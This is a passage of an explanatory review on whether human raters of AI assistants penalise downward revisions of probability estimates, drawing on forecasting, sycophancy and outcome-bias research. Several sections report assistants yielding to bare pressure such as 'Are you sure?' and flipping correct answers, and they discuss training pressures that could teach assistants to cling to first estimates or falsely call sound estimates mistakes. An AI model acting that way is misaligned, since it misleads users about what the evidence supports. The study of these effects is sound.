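# Do human raters punish AI models for lowering their confidence during a conversation?

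## What a downward revision is and when it is right

A downward revision occurs when an AI assistant lowers the probability it gave earlier in the same conversation to a named event or to its own answer being right. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from human judgment. Their developers show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This works as far as people prefer good answers, but probability estimates are hard to judge because an estimate can be right when it is made and look foolish a month later. An assistant that changes its estimate during a conversation may also seem unreliable to the person judging it, even when new facts meant it could not honestly keep the old one. If people mark assistants down for revising, training will teach assistants to stick to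 their first number.

In a hypothetical conversation, a user asks whether the city council will approve a new bridge by the end of the year, and the assistant puts the probability at 70%. The user then pastes in a news item reporting that the finance committee has postponed its hearing on the bridge. The assistant lowers its estimate to 40%, explaining that a postponed hearing often comes before a failed vote. In December the council approves the bridge.

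With the result in hand, 70% was the better number. Whether the assistant should have moved is a different matter, and it turns on how much a postponed hearing tells anyone about the vote. Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in terms of odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it fails to happen. A probability of 70% is odds of 7:3. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) lists as the odds ratio rule, new evidence multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the event will happen, over how probable it is if the event won't. Suppose that committees postpone 20% of hearings on projects that go on to win approval, and 70% of hearings on projects that don't. The postponement is then 3.5 times likelier if the bridge will fail, and

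$$\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{0.2}{0.7}=\frac{2}{3}$$

Odds of 2:3 are a probability of 40%. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 projects like this one, 70 win approval and 30 don't. Committees postpone hearings on 14 of the 70 and 21 of the 30. Of those 35 postponed projects, 14 (40%) still win approval, as the bridge did.

So the assistant lowered its estimate by the right amount. Staying at 70% would have been a mistake, and dropping to 15% would have been too large a revision. The right amount depends on the two likelihoods. If committees postponed hearings just as often for projects that succeed as for projects that fail, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the estimate should have stayed at 70%.

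A contradicted revision is one that moves away from the eventual outcome, as this one did. If the council had voted the bridge down, this would have been a vindicated revision, even though the assistant would have made the same change on the same evidence.

### What the revision costs and what it saves

The usual way to put a number on this is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The score goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His original version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2; the version now in common use for yes-or-no events counts one of them and runs from 0 to 1. For the bridge it gives these figures:

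| | Council approves | Council does not approve | Average when the true probability is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Revise to 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The last column weights the two outcomes by how often they occur: 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.33 for holding, and 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24 for revising. Revising has the lower average penalty. This would be true with other numbers too, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters expect their best score when they state their true probability. But if the council approves, the revision quadruples the penalty, and anyone who judges the assistant by that case alone will conclude that it abandoned a good forecast.

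After a correct downward revision to 40%, the event still happens 40% of the time, and the revision then looks wrong. The same holds for any other probability, so a small revision from high confidence will usually look wrong even when it is correct. Suppose good evidence lowers an estimate from 95% to 80%. The revision improves the expected Brier score from 0.1825 to 0.16, but the event still happens four times in five. A person who rated such correct revisions only by outcome would mark down 80% of them.

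Calibration, the other common measure, doesn't reveal whether an assistant refuses to revise. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that things given 70% happen about 70% of the time. In the example of the 100 projects, an assistant that answers 70% for all of them and ignores every news item is perfectly calibrated, because 70 projects win approval. Its average Brier score is 0.21. An assistant that uses the news goes down to 40% for the 35 postponed projects and up to about 86% for the other 65. It is also calibrated, but its average score is about 0.16. Brier's own worked example shows the same thing. It covers ten occasions, with rain on three of them. The forecasts he tabulated scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 despite matching the frequency of rain exactly.

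Brier worried that forecasters who know how their employer will grade them may adjust their forecasts to get a better grade, so he wanted a scheme that "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". Human preference is also a grading scheme, and AI developers apply it to their models on a very large scale.

### Lower probability, lower confidence, and giving way

When the assistant went from 70% to 40%, it lowered the probability of a named event. That probability is different from the assistant's confidence in its best yes-or-no answer, which went from 70% confidence in "yes" to 60% confidence in "no". If the evidence had been strong enough to lower the estimate to 10%, the assistant would have been 90% confident in "no", and so more confident in its answer than it was at the start.

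Researchers often ask models directly how confident they are in an answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model sees a question and its own earlier answer, and chooses one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", for the probability that the answer is correct. A model can change its answer during a conversation without becoming less confident. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of which quantity a user message changes, cites earlier work in which the likelihood a model assigned to its answer could rise as persuasion switched that answer to a wrong one. A test for revision penalties therefore has to specify which number went down.

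Suppose the user instead responds to the 70% estimate with only "I don't think so. Are you sure?" If the assistant drops to 40%, the transcript looks much as before, but no new information justifies the change. This is sycophancy, agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy, and it is common. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that assistants challenged with "Are you sure?" usually changed their answers, and went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separated sycophancy from justified revision in four small open models. Each model answered a question and then received either a bare assertion of a wrong answer or a reference note supporting the right one. Averaged over four datasets, the bare assertion flipped 17% to 74% of correct answers,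 depending on the model, and the reference note corrected 54% to 64% of wrong ones.

Their attempts to stop models from yielding to pressure often made the models worse at correcting themselves when given good evidence. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset, yielding fell by 33 percentage points, but correction in response to good evidence fell by about 50. Fixing a revision penalty carries the opposite risk, since a model that learns to revise more freely may also learn to yield to pressure.

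Under Bayes' rule, an objection that is equally likely whether the assistant is right or wrong has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the assistant's confidence. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, found that a bare complaint lowered the confidence of AI agents equally on correct and incorrect work, so the drop carried no information about which work was correct. But some objections do carry information. For example, if the doubting user works for the council, even "I don't think so" is some evidence that the assistant is wrong.

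*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) elicits a model's probability for an outcome under the evidence alone, then with an unnamed third party's opinion added, then with the same opinion coming from the user. It attributes the extra movement in the last condition to sycophancy. It also checks whether a model's revised probability follows from its own earlier numbers. In the bridge example, a prior of 0.7 and likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.7 imply a revised probability of 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.21), or 0.4. *BASIL* examines only the probabilities a model outputs and makes no claim about what goes on inside the model.

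Atwell and colleagues' BASIL check has an advantage here because it can assess a revision without knowing the outcome. Ma and colleagues count a flip as bad if the model abandons a correct answer under pressure and as good if evidence leads it to one. Bui sorts revisions by whether the work passes its tests afterwards. Both schemes suit questions with a settled answer, where good evidence nearly always points towards the truth, but neither covers the bridge example, where good evidence pointed away from what later happened. The BASIL check passes both the revision that later events contradicted and the one they vindicated.

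### From a rater's choice to a trained assistant

A rater is a person who compares or scores a model's answers, either a paid contractor or an ordinary user pressing a thumbs-up button. Preference data record which of two or more answers a rater preferred. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on training from human feedback, describes how a rater reads a conversation, sees two candidate replies and marks a preference, often on a five- or eight-point scale. Developers then usually reduce that rating to "chosen" and "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that reply to the other, so both may be wrong. In longer conversations, raters usually judge only the final turn.

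From these records developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The standard recipe comes from a 1952 statistical model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, which turns paired comparisons into scores. If *x* is the conversation so far and *r* the score, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

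Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices, and the developer then trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, the lecture that accompanies the book, Lambert complains that one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone and length as well as the rater's own psychology, and that developers then optimize hard for it.

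Even a mild dislike of revision among raters would affect training. Suppose the committee postpones its hearing, and raters compare two otherwise equally good replies, one that lowers the estimate from 70% to 40% and one that keeps it at 70%. If raters pick the unchanged estimate 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that reply a score about 0.41 higher, and training pushes the assistant towards higher-scoring replies.

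The formula also shows why such a dislike is hard to find in existing records. It contains only differences between replies to the same conversation, so anything the replies share, including the assistant's earlier 70%, cancels out. Comparisons of this kind can train a reward model that, after an estimate of 70%, scores a reply near 70% above one at 40%, but they can't show whether raters dislike the change of mind or just think 40% is too low. The revision penalty is the loss in rating that comes from having revised, with the final probability and its justification held equal. Measuring it requires two conversations that end on the same 40% for the same reasons, only one of which began at 70%.

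A bias against downward revisions could have several sources. Raters may read a changed number as a sign of incompetence, or may have seen models give in to users so often that they distrust every downward revision. A developer's instructions, which outsiders seldom see, may tell raters to reward consistency. A reward model may learn to penalize doubtful wording from ratings of ordinary single answers, then apply that penalty to revisions, even if no rater ever saw one. Many teams now use AI-generated preferences in place of human ones, so the bias could also come from an automated judge.

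An outcome can affect a rating only if the rater knows it. A contractor who compares two replies minutes after the model wrote them can't know how the council will vote, so only the change itself can put the contractor off. But a user who comes back in January to leave a thumbs-down may know the result, and so may contractors if a developer builds comparisons from old questions that have since resolved. Their ratings can then be affected by outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people could know at the time.

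### Where the evidence comes from

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested AI preference data for a penalty on downward revisions. The closest is a human evaluation in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), in which 45 annotators read transcripts of models changing their stated beliefs during an argument and mostly judged the changes reasonable in direction and size. But the evaluation didn't single out downward revisions, and a person can find a change reasonable and still prefer an assistant that never changed its stated beliefs.

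The remaining evidence comes from related cases. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that raters and a reward model both marked down expressions of uncertainty within a single answer, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several reward models usually scored a wrong answer even lower when it included an admission of doubt. The pattern is weaker across whole conversations. *The State of HUMAINE*, by the research-participant recruitment company Prolific, analysed about 49,000 votes between pairs of models and found that the better-calibrated model was slightly less likely to win. The odds ratio was 0.91, equivalent to about 48 wins in 100 in an otherwise even match. Automated judges scored the calibration, and none of these three analyses isolates cases in which an assistant changed its estimate.

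Research on human forecasters addresses revision more directly, though it is further from AI. It also offers evidence about what raters respond to when they read a forecast. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the length of forecasters' written reasoning and the patterns in it predicted people's ratings much better than they predicted accuracy.

One chatbot experiment, however, suggests that people trust a bot more when it corrects its own error than when another source does. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a bot that made a false claim about health or nutrition. Those who then saw the bot correct itself rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 when an expert chatbot made the correction and 4.76 when a web page did. But unlike the bridge assistant, this bot had made an error,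 and the experiment had no comparison group whose bot stood by its first claim.

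## How people judge a forecaster who lowers an estimate

The closest experiment to a direct test was about climate forecasts and did not involve AI. In *When probabilities change*, Hohle and Teigen (2019) asked people how accurate a forecast was if the event then occurred. Participants judged a 40% forecast less accurate when it had been lowered from 50% than when it was the only forecast given.

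Both forecasters ended at 40%, but participants gave a lower rating to the one who had started at 50%. This is a revision penalty for a contradicted revision, and it is hard to defend as a judgment of accuracy. If the event happens, a forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and a forecast of 40% has a score of 0.36, where lower is better. The forecaster who revised therefore had the better forecast at first and an equal one afterward. A reader who averaged that forecaster's two estimates would have credited them with 45% and rated them higher than the other forecaster.

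### A revision read as a trend

Hohle and Teigen explain this by the trend effect, in which people who see one revision expect another in the same direction. Someone who has seen a forecast fall from 50% to 40% expects it to fall to 30%, and a 30% forecast for an event that happens would score 0.49.

In an early experiment on the effect, 62 Norwegian students read that a climate scientist now put the chance of a certain temperature rise at 70%. Students told that her previous estimate was 60% guessed, on average, that her next would be about 75%, while those told it was 80% guessed about 62%. Only a small minority expected her estimate to stay at 70%.

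They should have expected exactly that, at least as a best guess. A forecaster who expects to say 60% next year already has grounds for saying 60% today. Her current number should equal the average of the numbers she might move to, each weighted by its probability. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and the bridge example obeys it. Before the finance committee was due to meet, there was a 35% chance of a postponement, which would take the assistant down to 40%, and a 65% chance of no postponement, which would take it up to about 86%. The weighted average is

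$$0.35\times 0.40+0.65\times 0.86\approx 0.70$$

which is where the assistant already stood. It could be sure that it would move, but it couldn't know which way.

Human forecasters do break the rule that one revision shouldn't predict the direction of the next. If they habitually revise too little, a second revision in the same direction becomes likely, and a reader who knows this can reasonably expect one. That reasoning applies less well to a computer model, yet a follow-up with 243 Americans found much the same pattern when the forecasts were said to come from a computer. About 68% of those readers expected the trend to continue, compared with 73% of readers who thought a scientist had made the forecasts. It probably isn't safe to assume that readers would treat an AI assistant's revisions differently.

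Hohle and Teigen also found the effect even when readers stopped to consider reasons for the revision or when two different experts had made the two forecasts. It disappeared when readers saw an earlier number that went against the trend, such as 70% before a move from 60% to 70%. Most conversations with an assistant will contain only two estimates, the original and one revision, which are enough for people to see a trend.

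Related work has found similar but somewhat mixed results. Medical Xpress' *New research uncovers why an increase in probability feels riskier* (2016) describes experiments by the management researcher Sam Maglio and a colleague in which a 30% chance felt more likely after an upward revision than after a downward one. *Trend effects on perceived avalanche hazard* (2021) reports three experiments with the target audience of national avalanche warning services. An irrelevant trend changed how dangerous participants thought conditions were, but the effect ran in opposite directions for different perceptions of the risk.

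The trend effect can help or hurt an assistant that lowers its estimate, so it isn't by itself a general dislike of revision. If people hear "40%, down from 70%" as something like 25%, they will think worse of the assistant than 40% warrants when the council approves the bridge, and better of it when the council votes the bridge down. A rater who doesn't know the result would think the estimate is lower than it is, and whether that helps or hurts the assistant would depend on what the rater already believed about the bridge.

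### Snow forecasts and trust

Weather forecasters sometimes hold back an update because they fear that changing their forecast will make the public trust them less. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, tested whether it does in three experiments with psychology students at the University of Washington. Participants advised schools whether to close, under a rule that schools should close for six or more inches of snow. For each school, they saw Monday's forecast of Wednesday's snowfall and then Tuesday's, gave their advice, and learned how much snow fell. They lost points for unnecessary closures and missed storms, and at the end the experimenters exchanged points for cash.

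Participants rated their trust on a six-point scale after each forecast and again after the outcome. A pair of forecasts counted as consistent if the Monday and Tuesday figures matched, and as accurate if the Tuesday figure matched the snowfall exactly. The effects below are in Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations. The last two columns show the loss of trust due to inconsistency, in rating points.

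| Experiment | Participants analysed | Inconsistency (*d*, after outcome) | Inaccuracy (*d*, after outcome) | Points lost to inconsistency before outcome | Points lost to inconsistency after outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

People trusted a forecaster less for changing the forecast, but they minded a wrong forecast more. In the first experiment, inconsistency made a significant difference only when the Tuesday forecast turned out right. This fits poorly with the idea that raters punish revisions mainly when the revised forecast turns out wrong. Burgeno and Joslyn point out that the result is partly due to the experiment's design. The revisions that ended in an accurate forecast were two inches and always crossed the six-inch line, so they changed the advice. The revisions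 that ended in an inaccurate forecast were one inch and never crossed it.

The third experiment made every revision two inches and had it cross the line, which removed this difference. Inconsistency now lowered trust whether or not the final forecast was right, but the drop was still larger when the forecast was right (3.21 against 3.70) than when it was wrong (2.89 against 3.11). Perhaps people already have so little trust in a forecaster who has just got the snowfall wrong that inconsistency can't lower it much further.

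Those comparisons hold the final forecast fixed, which is the proper way to isolate a revision penalty. A forecaster deciding whether to revise faces a different comparison, because holding and revising lead to different final forecasts. The third experiment happens to allow it. Whenever a revision there proved wrong, the abandoned Monday forecast had been exactly right: seven inches, cut to five, and then seven inches fell. Rearranged as a choice between holding and revising, the average trust ratings are these:

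| | Snowfall matches the first forecast | Snowfall matches the new figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the first forecast | 3.70 | 3.11 |
| Revise to the new figure | 2.89 | 3.21 |

Forecasters who revised an estimate were trusted 0.10 points more than those who held if the revision proved right, and 0.81 points less if it proved wrong. If *p* is the probability that the new figure is the right one, revising raises expected trust only when 0.10*p* is greater than 0.81(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above about 89%. Revising improves expected accuracy whenever *p* is above 50%, so a forecaster who learned from these ratings would learn to keep some estimates that the evidence justified changing. The 89% threshold is calculated from group averages, and the 0.10 gain isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. But the first experiment found a clearer gain of 0.29 for revising correctly over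 holding wrongly, which would still put the threshold at about 74%.

Burgeno and Joslyn conclude nearly the opposite, that forecasters shouldn't sacrifice accuracy for consistency. Their advice makes sense for weather offices, whose later forecasts are better on average. Keeping an old forecast would make them less accurate, and accuracy is what users care about most. The advice is less reassuring when a developer optimizes an assistant using individual ratings, because some of those ratings will come from people who have just seen a reasonable revision turn out to be wrong.

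The losses of trust before the outcome are the relevant figures for a contractor who rates an answer minutes after the model wrote it. Burgeno and Joslyn call this effect smaller than the one after the outcome, based on *d*, but the two hardly differ in rating points. If the differences between people follow a normal curve, the reported test statistics imply, as a rough estimate, that about 59%, 61% and 69% of participants in the three experiments trusted the consistent forecasts more, averaged over the trials. A single comparison of two answers is noisier than an average over many trials, so the share of votes for the consistent answer would be closer to half.

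Several things limit the comparison with human ratings of AI models. The forecasts were mostly in inches, not probabilities, and nobody told participants why a forecast had changed. The reported effect of inconsistency on trust combines upward and downward revisions, which were equally common, so the experiments measure a dislike of change in general.

The snowfall experiments also give little support to the trend effect. When a forecast had fallen, only 12% of participants' own estimates in the first experiment, and 8% in the third, were lower than the latest figure. Participants gave the Tuesday forecast at least seven times the weight of the Monday one. The difference may be partly because they were predicting snow, with money at stake, while the Norwegian students were predicting a scientist's next report. People can apparently treat the latest forecast as the best guess and still trust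 the forecaster a little less for changing it.

Participants also expected a wider range of snowfall when the two forecasts differed, so a forecaster who hides a revision withholds a warning about uncertainty. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was well below the threshold for closing schools, participants closed them 23% of the time after a revision and 9% of the time after a steady forecast.

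### When the forecaster also gives a probability

An assistant that lowers an estimate from 70% to 40% states its uncertainty both times, whereas most of the snow forecasts stated none. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, tested whether stating a probability protects trust when a forecast changes. They gave 398 students 130 forecast pairs, nearly all taken from records of a snowstorm in the eastern United States. All the students saw the predicted snowfall in inches, and half also saw the probability of six inches or more.

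Stated probabilities raised trust, cutting the odds of a lower rating by about 20%. They also reduced the loss of trust after wrong forecasts and led to better decisions about closing schools. Unexpectedly, inconsistency also raised trust this time. Each extra inch between the two forecasts multiplied the odds of a lower trust rating by 0.93. The effect was stronger among students who saw probabilities (0.90) than among the others (0.96).

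One explanation for the higher trust is that participants often saw the revisions confirmed. About 61% of the revisions went up, and only 31% crossed the six-inch line. In 72% of the upward revisions, even more snow fell than the latest forecast had predicted. But inconsistency also raised the trust ratings that participants gave before they learned a trial's outcome, so confirmation can't fully explain the effect unless they had learned the pattern from earlier trials. Burgeno and Joslyn also suggest that a visible change works like a statement of uncertainty and makes the forecaster seem less wrong afterwards.

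The result is encouraging for assistants that state probabilities, but less so for downward revisions. Those were the minority, and the experimenters had created 19 of the 26 downward pairs by reversing the order of upward ones. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that people care whether a revision changes what they should do. The effect of inconsistency was most negative when every revision crossed the closing line, and it was positive when most didn't. If so, the bridge assistant's drop from 70% to 40% is risky because it turns "probably" into "probably not", while a drop from 95% to 80% might pass without complaint.

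### Consistency as a sign of skill

*Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011) offers one explanation of why perfectly rational observers might trust a forecaster less for changing a number before the result is in. Its model has two kinds of people, who must choose twice between the same two options. Skilled people know from the start which option is right for them. Unskilled people get an unreliable hint before the first choice and another hint, at least as good, before the second. Everyone wants to be right and also wants others to think them skilled.

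Suppose the second hint contradicts the first, and let *l* be the probability, given both hints, that the first choice was right. Switching raises an unskilled person's chance of being right from *l* to 1 − *l*, a gain of 1 − 2*l*. But skilled people never switch, so switching gives the person away. If α is the share of skilled people and β is the weight that a person puts on reputation, the exposure costs αβ. An unskilled person therefore repeats the first choice, against the evidence, whenever

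$$\alpha\beta\ \geq\ 1-2l$$

The bridge example fits this form if forecasters answer "yes" or "no" instead of giving a probability. After the postponed hearing, "yes" has a 40% chance of being right, so switching to "no" raises a forecaster's chance of being right from 40% to 60%. If half of all forecasters are skilled, an unskilled one will stick to "yes" as long as a reputation for skill is worth at least 0.4 times as much as being right. In this equilibrium every forecaster sticks to "yes", so the public can't use that choice to tell who is skilled. Forecasters stick because the public would conclude that anyone who switched was unskilled.

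In the experiment that accompanies the model, participants acting as employers saw how two others had performed on an estimation task and picked one of them to make another estimate. People whose estimates had been more consistent were significantly more likely to be picked. The estimators anticipated this and gave more consistent answers than a control group that no employer would judge. The published version, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017), reports that consistency did go with skill, so the employers had reason to favor it. Someone whose answers to the same problem keep changing without new information is probably guessing.

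Raters can go wrong when they apply this rule after new information has arrived. In the model, skilled people have nothing to learn, but a skilled forecaster of council votes learns from a postponed hearing and revises the estimate. In the earlier example of 100 projects, the skilled assistant was the one that changed its estimates in response to news. A rater would need to look at the evidence to tell the two situations apart, and a rater working quickly may look only at the two estimates.

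Of the studies here, this one's task is most like a paid rater's, because the employers had to choose between two candidates. However, they were choosing a person for future work, while a rater is supposed to choose the better reply. A rater who instead considers which assistant they would rather have is doing something close to what the employers did.

Committing to an estimate early can also make the final estimate worse. In a second experiment, Falk and Zimmermann had some participants commit to an estimate before they received useful information about the answer. Their final estimates were further from that information than those of participants who had made no commitment, and they earned less. In Li's (2003) theoretical model of experts who care about their careers, an average expert may similarly repeat a weak first report just to appear smart. Li raises the possibility of asking for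 a single report once all the evidence is in, which would remove that temptation. An employer can arrange this, but it is too late for a user who has already read an estimate of 70%.

### Wider ranges, lower numbers and negative words

A revision can also reduce trust by making the forecaster sound less sure. In *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, Løhre, Teigen and Hohle (2015) described a fictional climate scientist who had published two forecasts thirteen years apart, each a range such as 1.4 to 3.1°C of warming. In their first experiment, readers trusted the scientist more when the second range was narrower than the first than when it was wider. The second range was the same in both cases, so the difference in trust depended on the earlier forecast.

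Their second experiment moved one end of the range at a time. Widening the range by lowering its bottom end reduced trust, but widening it by raising the top end didn't. This hints that lowering an estimate reduces trust more than raising it, though the interaction in trust fell just short of conventional significance (p = .061). Løhre and colleagues had expected this asymmetry because a higher top end in a climate forecast reads as a warning of greater danger rather than a confession of ignorance. The asymmetry may therefore not carry over to forecasts that don't warn of danger, such as the chance that a council will approve a bridge, but it might carry over to an assistant that lowers its estimate of a medical or financial risk.

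A wide range is more likely to contain the truth than a narrow one, yet Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues found that people see wide ranges as less certain. Readers seem to take precision as a sign of confidence. If raters do the same with an assistant's numbers, its most careful revisions will look weakest to them.

An assistant that lowers its estimate can sound either less sure or more sure. A drop from 70% to 40% changes its best yes-or-no answer from yes to no and lowers its confidence in that answer from 70% to 60%. A further drop to 10% raises its confidence in no to 90%. If raters dislike doubt, they should object to the first drop and welcome the second. If they dislike inconsistency, they should object to both, though perhaps less to the second, because the answer stays the same.

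Wording can also affect how people judge a lowered estimate. In a lecture on framing, Teigen (2025) notes that "25% fat" and "75% fat free" can describe the same yoghurt but leave different impressions. The same goes for a 40% chance of approval and a 60% chance of failure. Many people would call the bridge assistant's first estimate "likely" and its second "unlikely", so the revision also replaces a positive word with a negative one. Across eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants, *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* found that people took negative terms for low probabilities to reflect less scientific consensus, and judged them less evidence-based, than positive terms for the same probabilities.

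None of those participants had seen anyone revise an estimate. A rater who marks down "It now looks unlikely that the council will approve" may therefore be reacting to the word "unlikely", and might have marked it down in a first answer too. Raters' dislike of change, doubt and negative words can all lower a rating after a downward revision, but only the dislike of change is a revision penalty.

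### Why a chatbot can gain by correcting itself

In Sen and Lee's experiment, by contrast, people trusted a chatbot more when it corrected its own false claim than when an expert chatbot or a web page corrected it. They also rated its expertise higher, at an average of 5.52 out of 7 after self-correction, compared with 4.72 after correction by the expert bot and 4.78 after correction by the web page. All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally, so the self-correcting bot wasn't simply more persuasive. Participants who saw the bot correct itself tended to say that it seemed honest, had made the original mistake in good faith, or was evidently able to learn.

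Every bot in the experiment had made an error, so the experiment can't show whether people rate a bot that corrects itself above one that was never wrong. Sen and Lee cite earlier work by Bluvstein and colleagues, in which people saw task-oriented agents that corrected their own errors as more humanlike and more capable than agents that made none. If that finding holds up, it is the strongest evidence that revising an answer can raise people's opinion of a machine beyond what it would have been without the error. Sen and Lee also cite research in which scientists who criticized their own work gained credibility with the public.

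This evidence is limited because the bot, Drew, had spent part of the conversation building rapport through small talk about favourite dishes, and it corrected itself only once. Sen and Lee point to research in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust in robots after repeated failures. An assistant that revises its estimate four times in a long conversation may get less credit for the fourth revision than Drew got for its only correction.

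### Errors, reasons and prompts

Drew differs from the snow forecaster in at least three ways, and any of them might account for the opposite results.

Drew corrected false claims, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron, so its listeners left with the true answer. A forecaster who goes from 70% to 40% can't offer that, because 70% was a reasonable estimate on the old evidence and nobody yet knows whether the bridge will be approved. An assistant could apologize for its first number to try to get the same credit as Drew. But the first number wasn't a mistake, and if raters reward the apology, training would teach assistants to call sound estimates mistakes.

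Drew also explained itself by asking for the user's reasoning, challenging it with evidence and inviting the user to reflect, whereas participants in the snow experiments saw only two numbers on two screens. A stated reason probably removes much of the suspicion that a forecaster is guessing, since it shows that the forecaster has new information, but none of these experiments varies the reason while holding the revision fixed. The wording of the reason may matter too. Juanchich (2024) summarizes research in which people trusted "it is very uncertain" more than "I am very uncertain", except when the speaker was an expert. Users should therefore trust "the committee has postponed its hearing" more than "I'm less sure than I was", unless they regard the assistant as an expert.

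Raters may misread a lowered estimate even when the assistant explains it. In Hohle and Teigen's experiments, people who considered reasons for a revision still expected the trend to continue. A rater could fully trust the assistant's explanation but still interpret its 40% as a lower figure, then fault the assistant for that lower figure when the council approves the bridge.

In a conversation with an assistant, the user usually prompts the revision, either with new information, like the news item about the committee, or by just asking "Are you sure?" None of these studies covers either case. Drew raised its own error without being asked, and the snow forecasts changed overnight. A user who pasted in the news item presumably expects the estimate to change and might think less of an assistant that ignored it. A user who only questioned a 70% estimate and got 40% in return has good reason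 to trust the assistant less. The two revisions can look alike to a contractor reading someone else's transcript quickly. If a dataset mixes them, raters will appear to punish downward revisions even if they are only punishing the assistant for backing down without new information.

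## What changes when the rater knows the outcome

In January, after the council has approved the bridge, a user scrolls back to the conversation in which the assistant lowered its estimate from 70% to 40%. Knowing the result can distort the user's rating in two ways. The first is outcome bias, which can occur even when the user judges the odds correctly. The user may accept that most projects with postponed hearings fail, and still rate the assistant lower because the bridge was approved. The second is hindsight bias, the belief that a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. The user may come to believe that approval had looked likely all along, even after the postponement. Such a user may sincerely try to judge the assistant on what it could have known, but will misjudge what that was.

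Outcome bias and hindsight bias call for different remedies. Telling raters to ignore the result is aimed at outcome bias, but it doesn't help a rater who misjudges how things looked beforehand. Reminding raters of the original odds can help with that misjudgment, but it doesn't address the tendency to judge a response by its result.

### Rating the same decision after success and failure

The classic experiment on outcome bias, by Baron and Hershey in 1988, had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) preregistered its main predictions and repeated one of the 1988 cases with 692 people online. Participants read about a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his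 physician decided to go ahead, and the operation either succeeded or failed. Participants then rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These are large effects. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads suggests that a person who read about a success would rate the physician's decision higher than a person who read about a failure about 78% of the time. Forgetting the risk can't explain the difference, because participants had to state the 8% figure correctly before giving a rating.

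Most participants didn't think it was a mistake to consider the outcome. When asked whether one should take it into account, they gave an average answer above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people said that outcomes shouldn't count, and even they rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). The effect size was *d* = 0.64, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. If a developer wants raters to judge a forecast by what the assistant knew at the time, most people don't do this by default and may not agree that they should.

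In the 1988 experiment, each participant rated the same decision with both outcomes, and some gave both the same rating because they remembered their earlier answer. Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one outcome, which is closer to a rater's position. A rater who knows that the council approved the bridge never sees the same conversation followed by a rejection, so nothing prompts them to consider that they would have rated the same reply higher if the council had rejected it.

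The replication used a single medical scenario and had no group that judged the decision without an outcome, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from credit for success and how much from blame for failure. It also concerned a choice rather than a forecast. The closest result for forecasts comes from Hohle and Teigen, whose participants knew that the event had occurred when they gave lower ratings to the forecaster who had lowered an estimate. In the replication, failure also hurt the physician's ratings more than the patient's, though the two scored about the same when the operation succeeded. People may judge advisers more harshly than those who choose for themselves, which would hurt an assistant's ratings, but one scenario is weak evidence for this.

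### How likely the outcome seems afterwards

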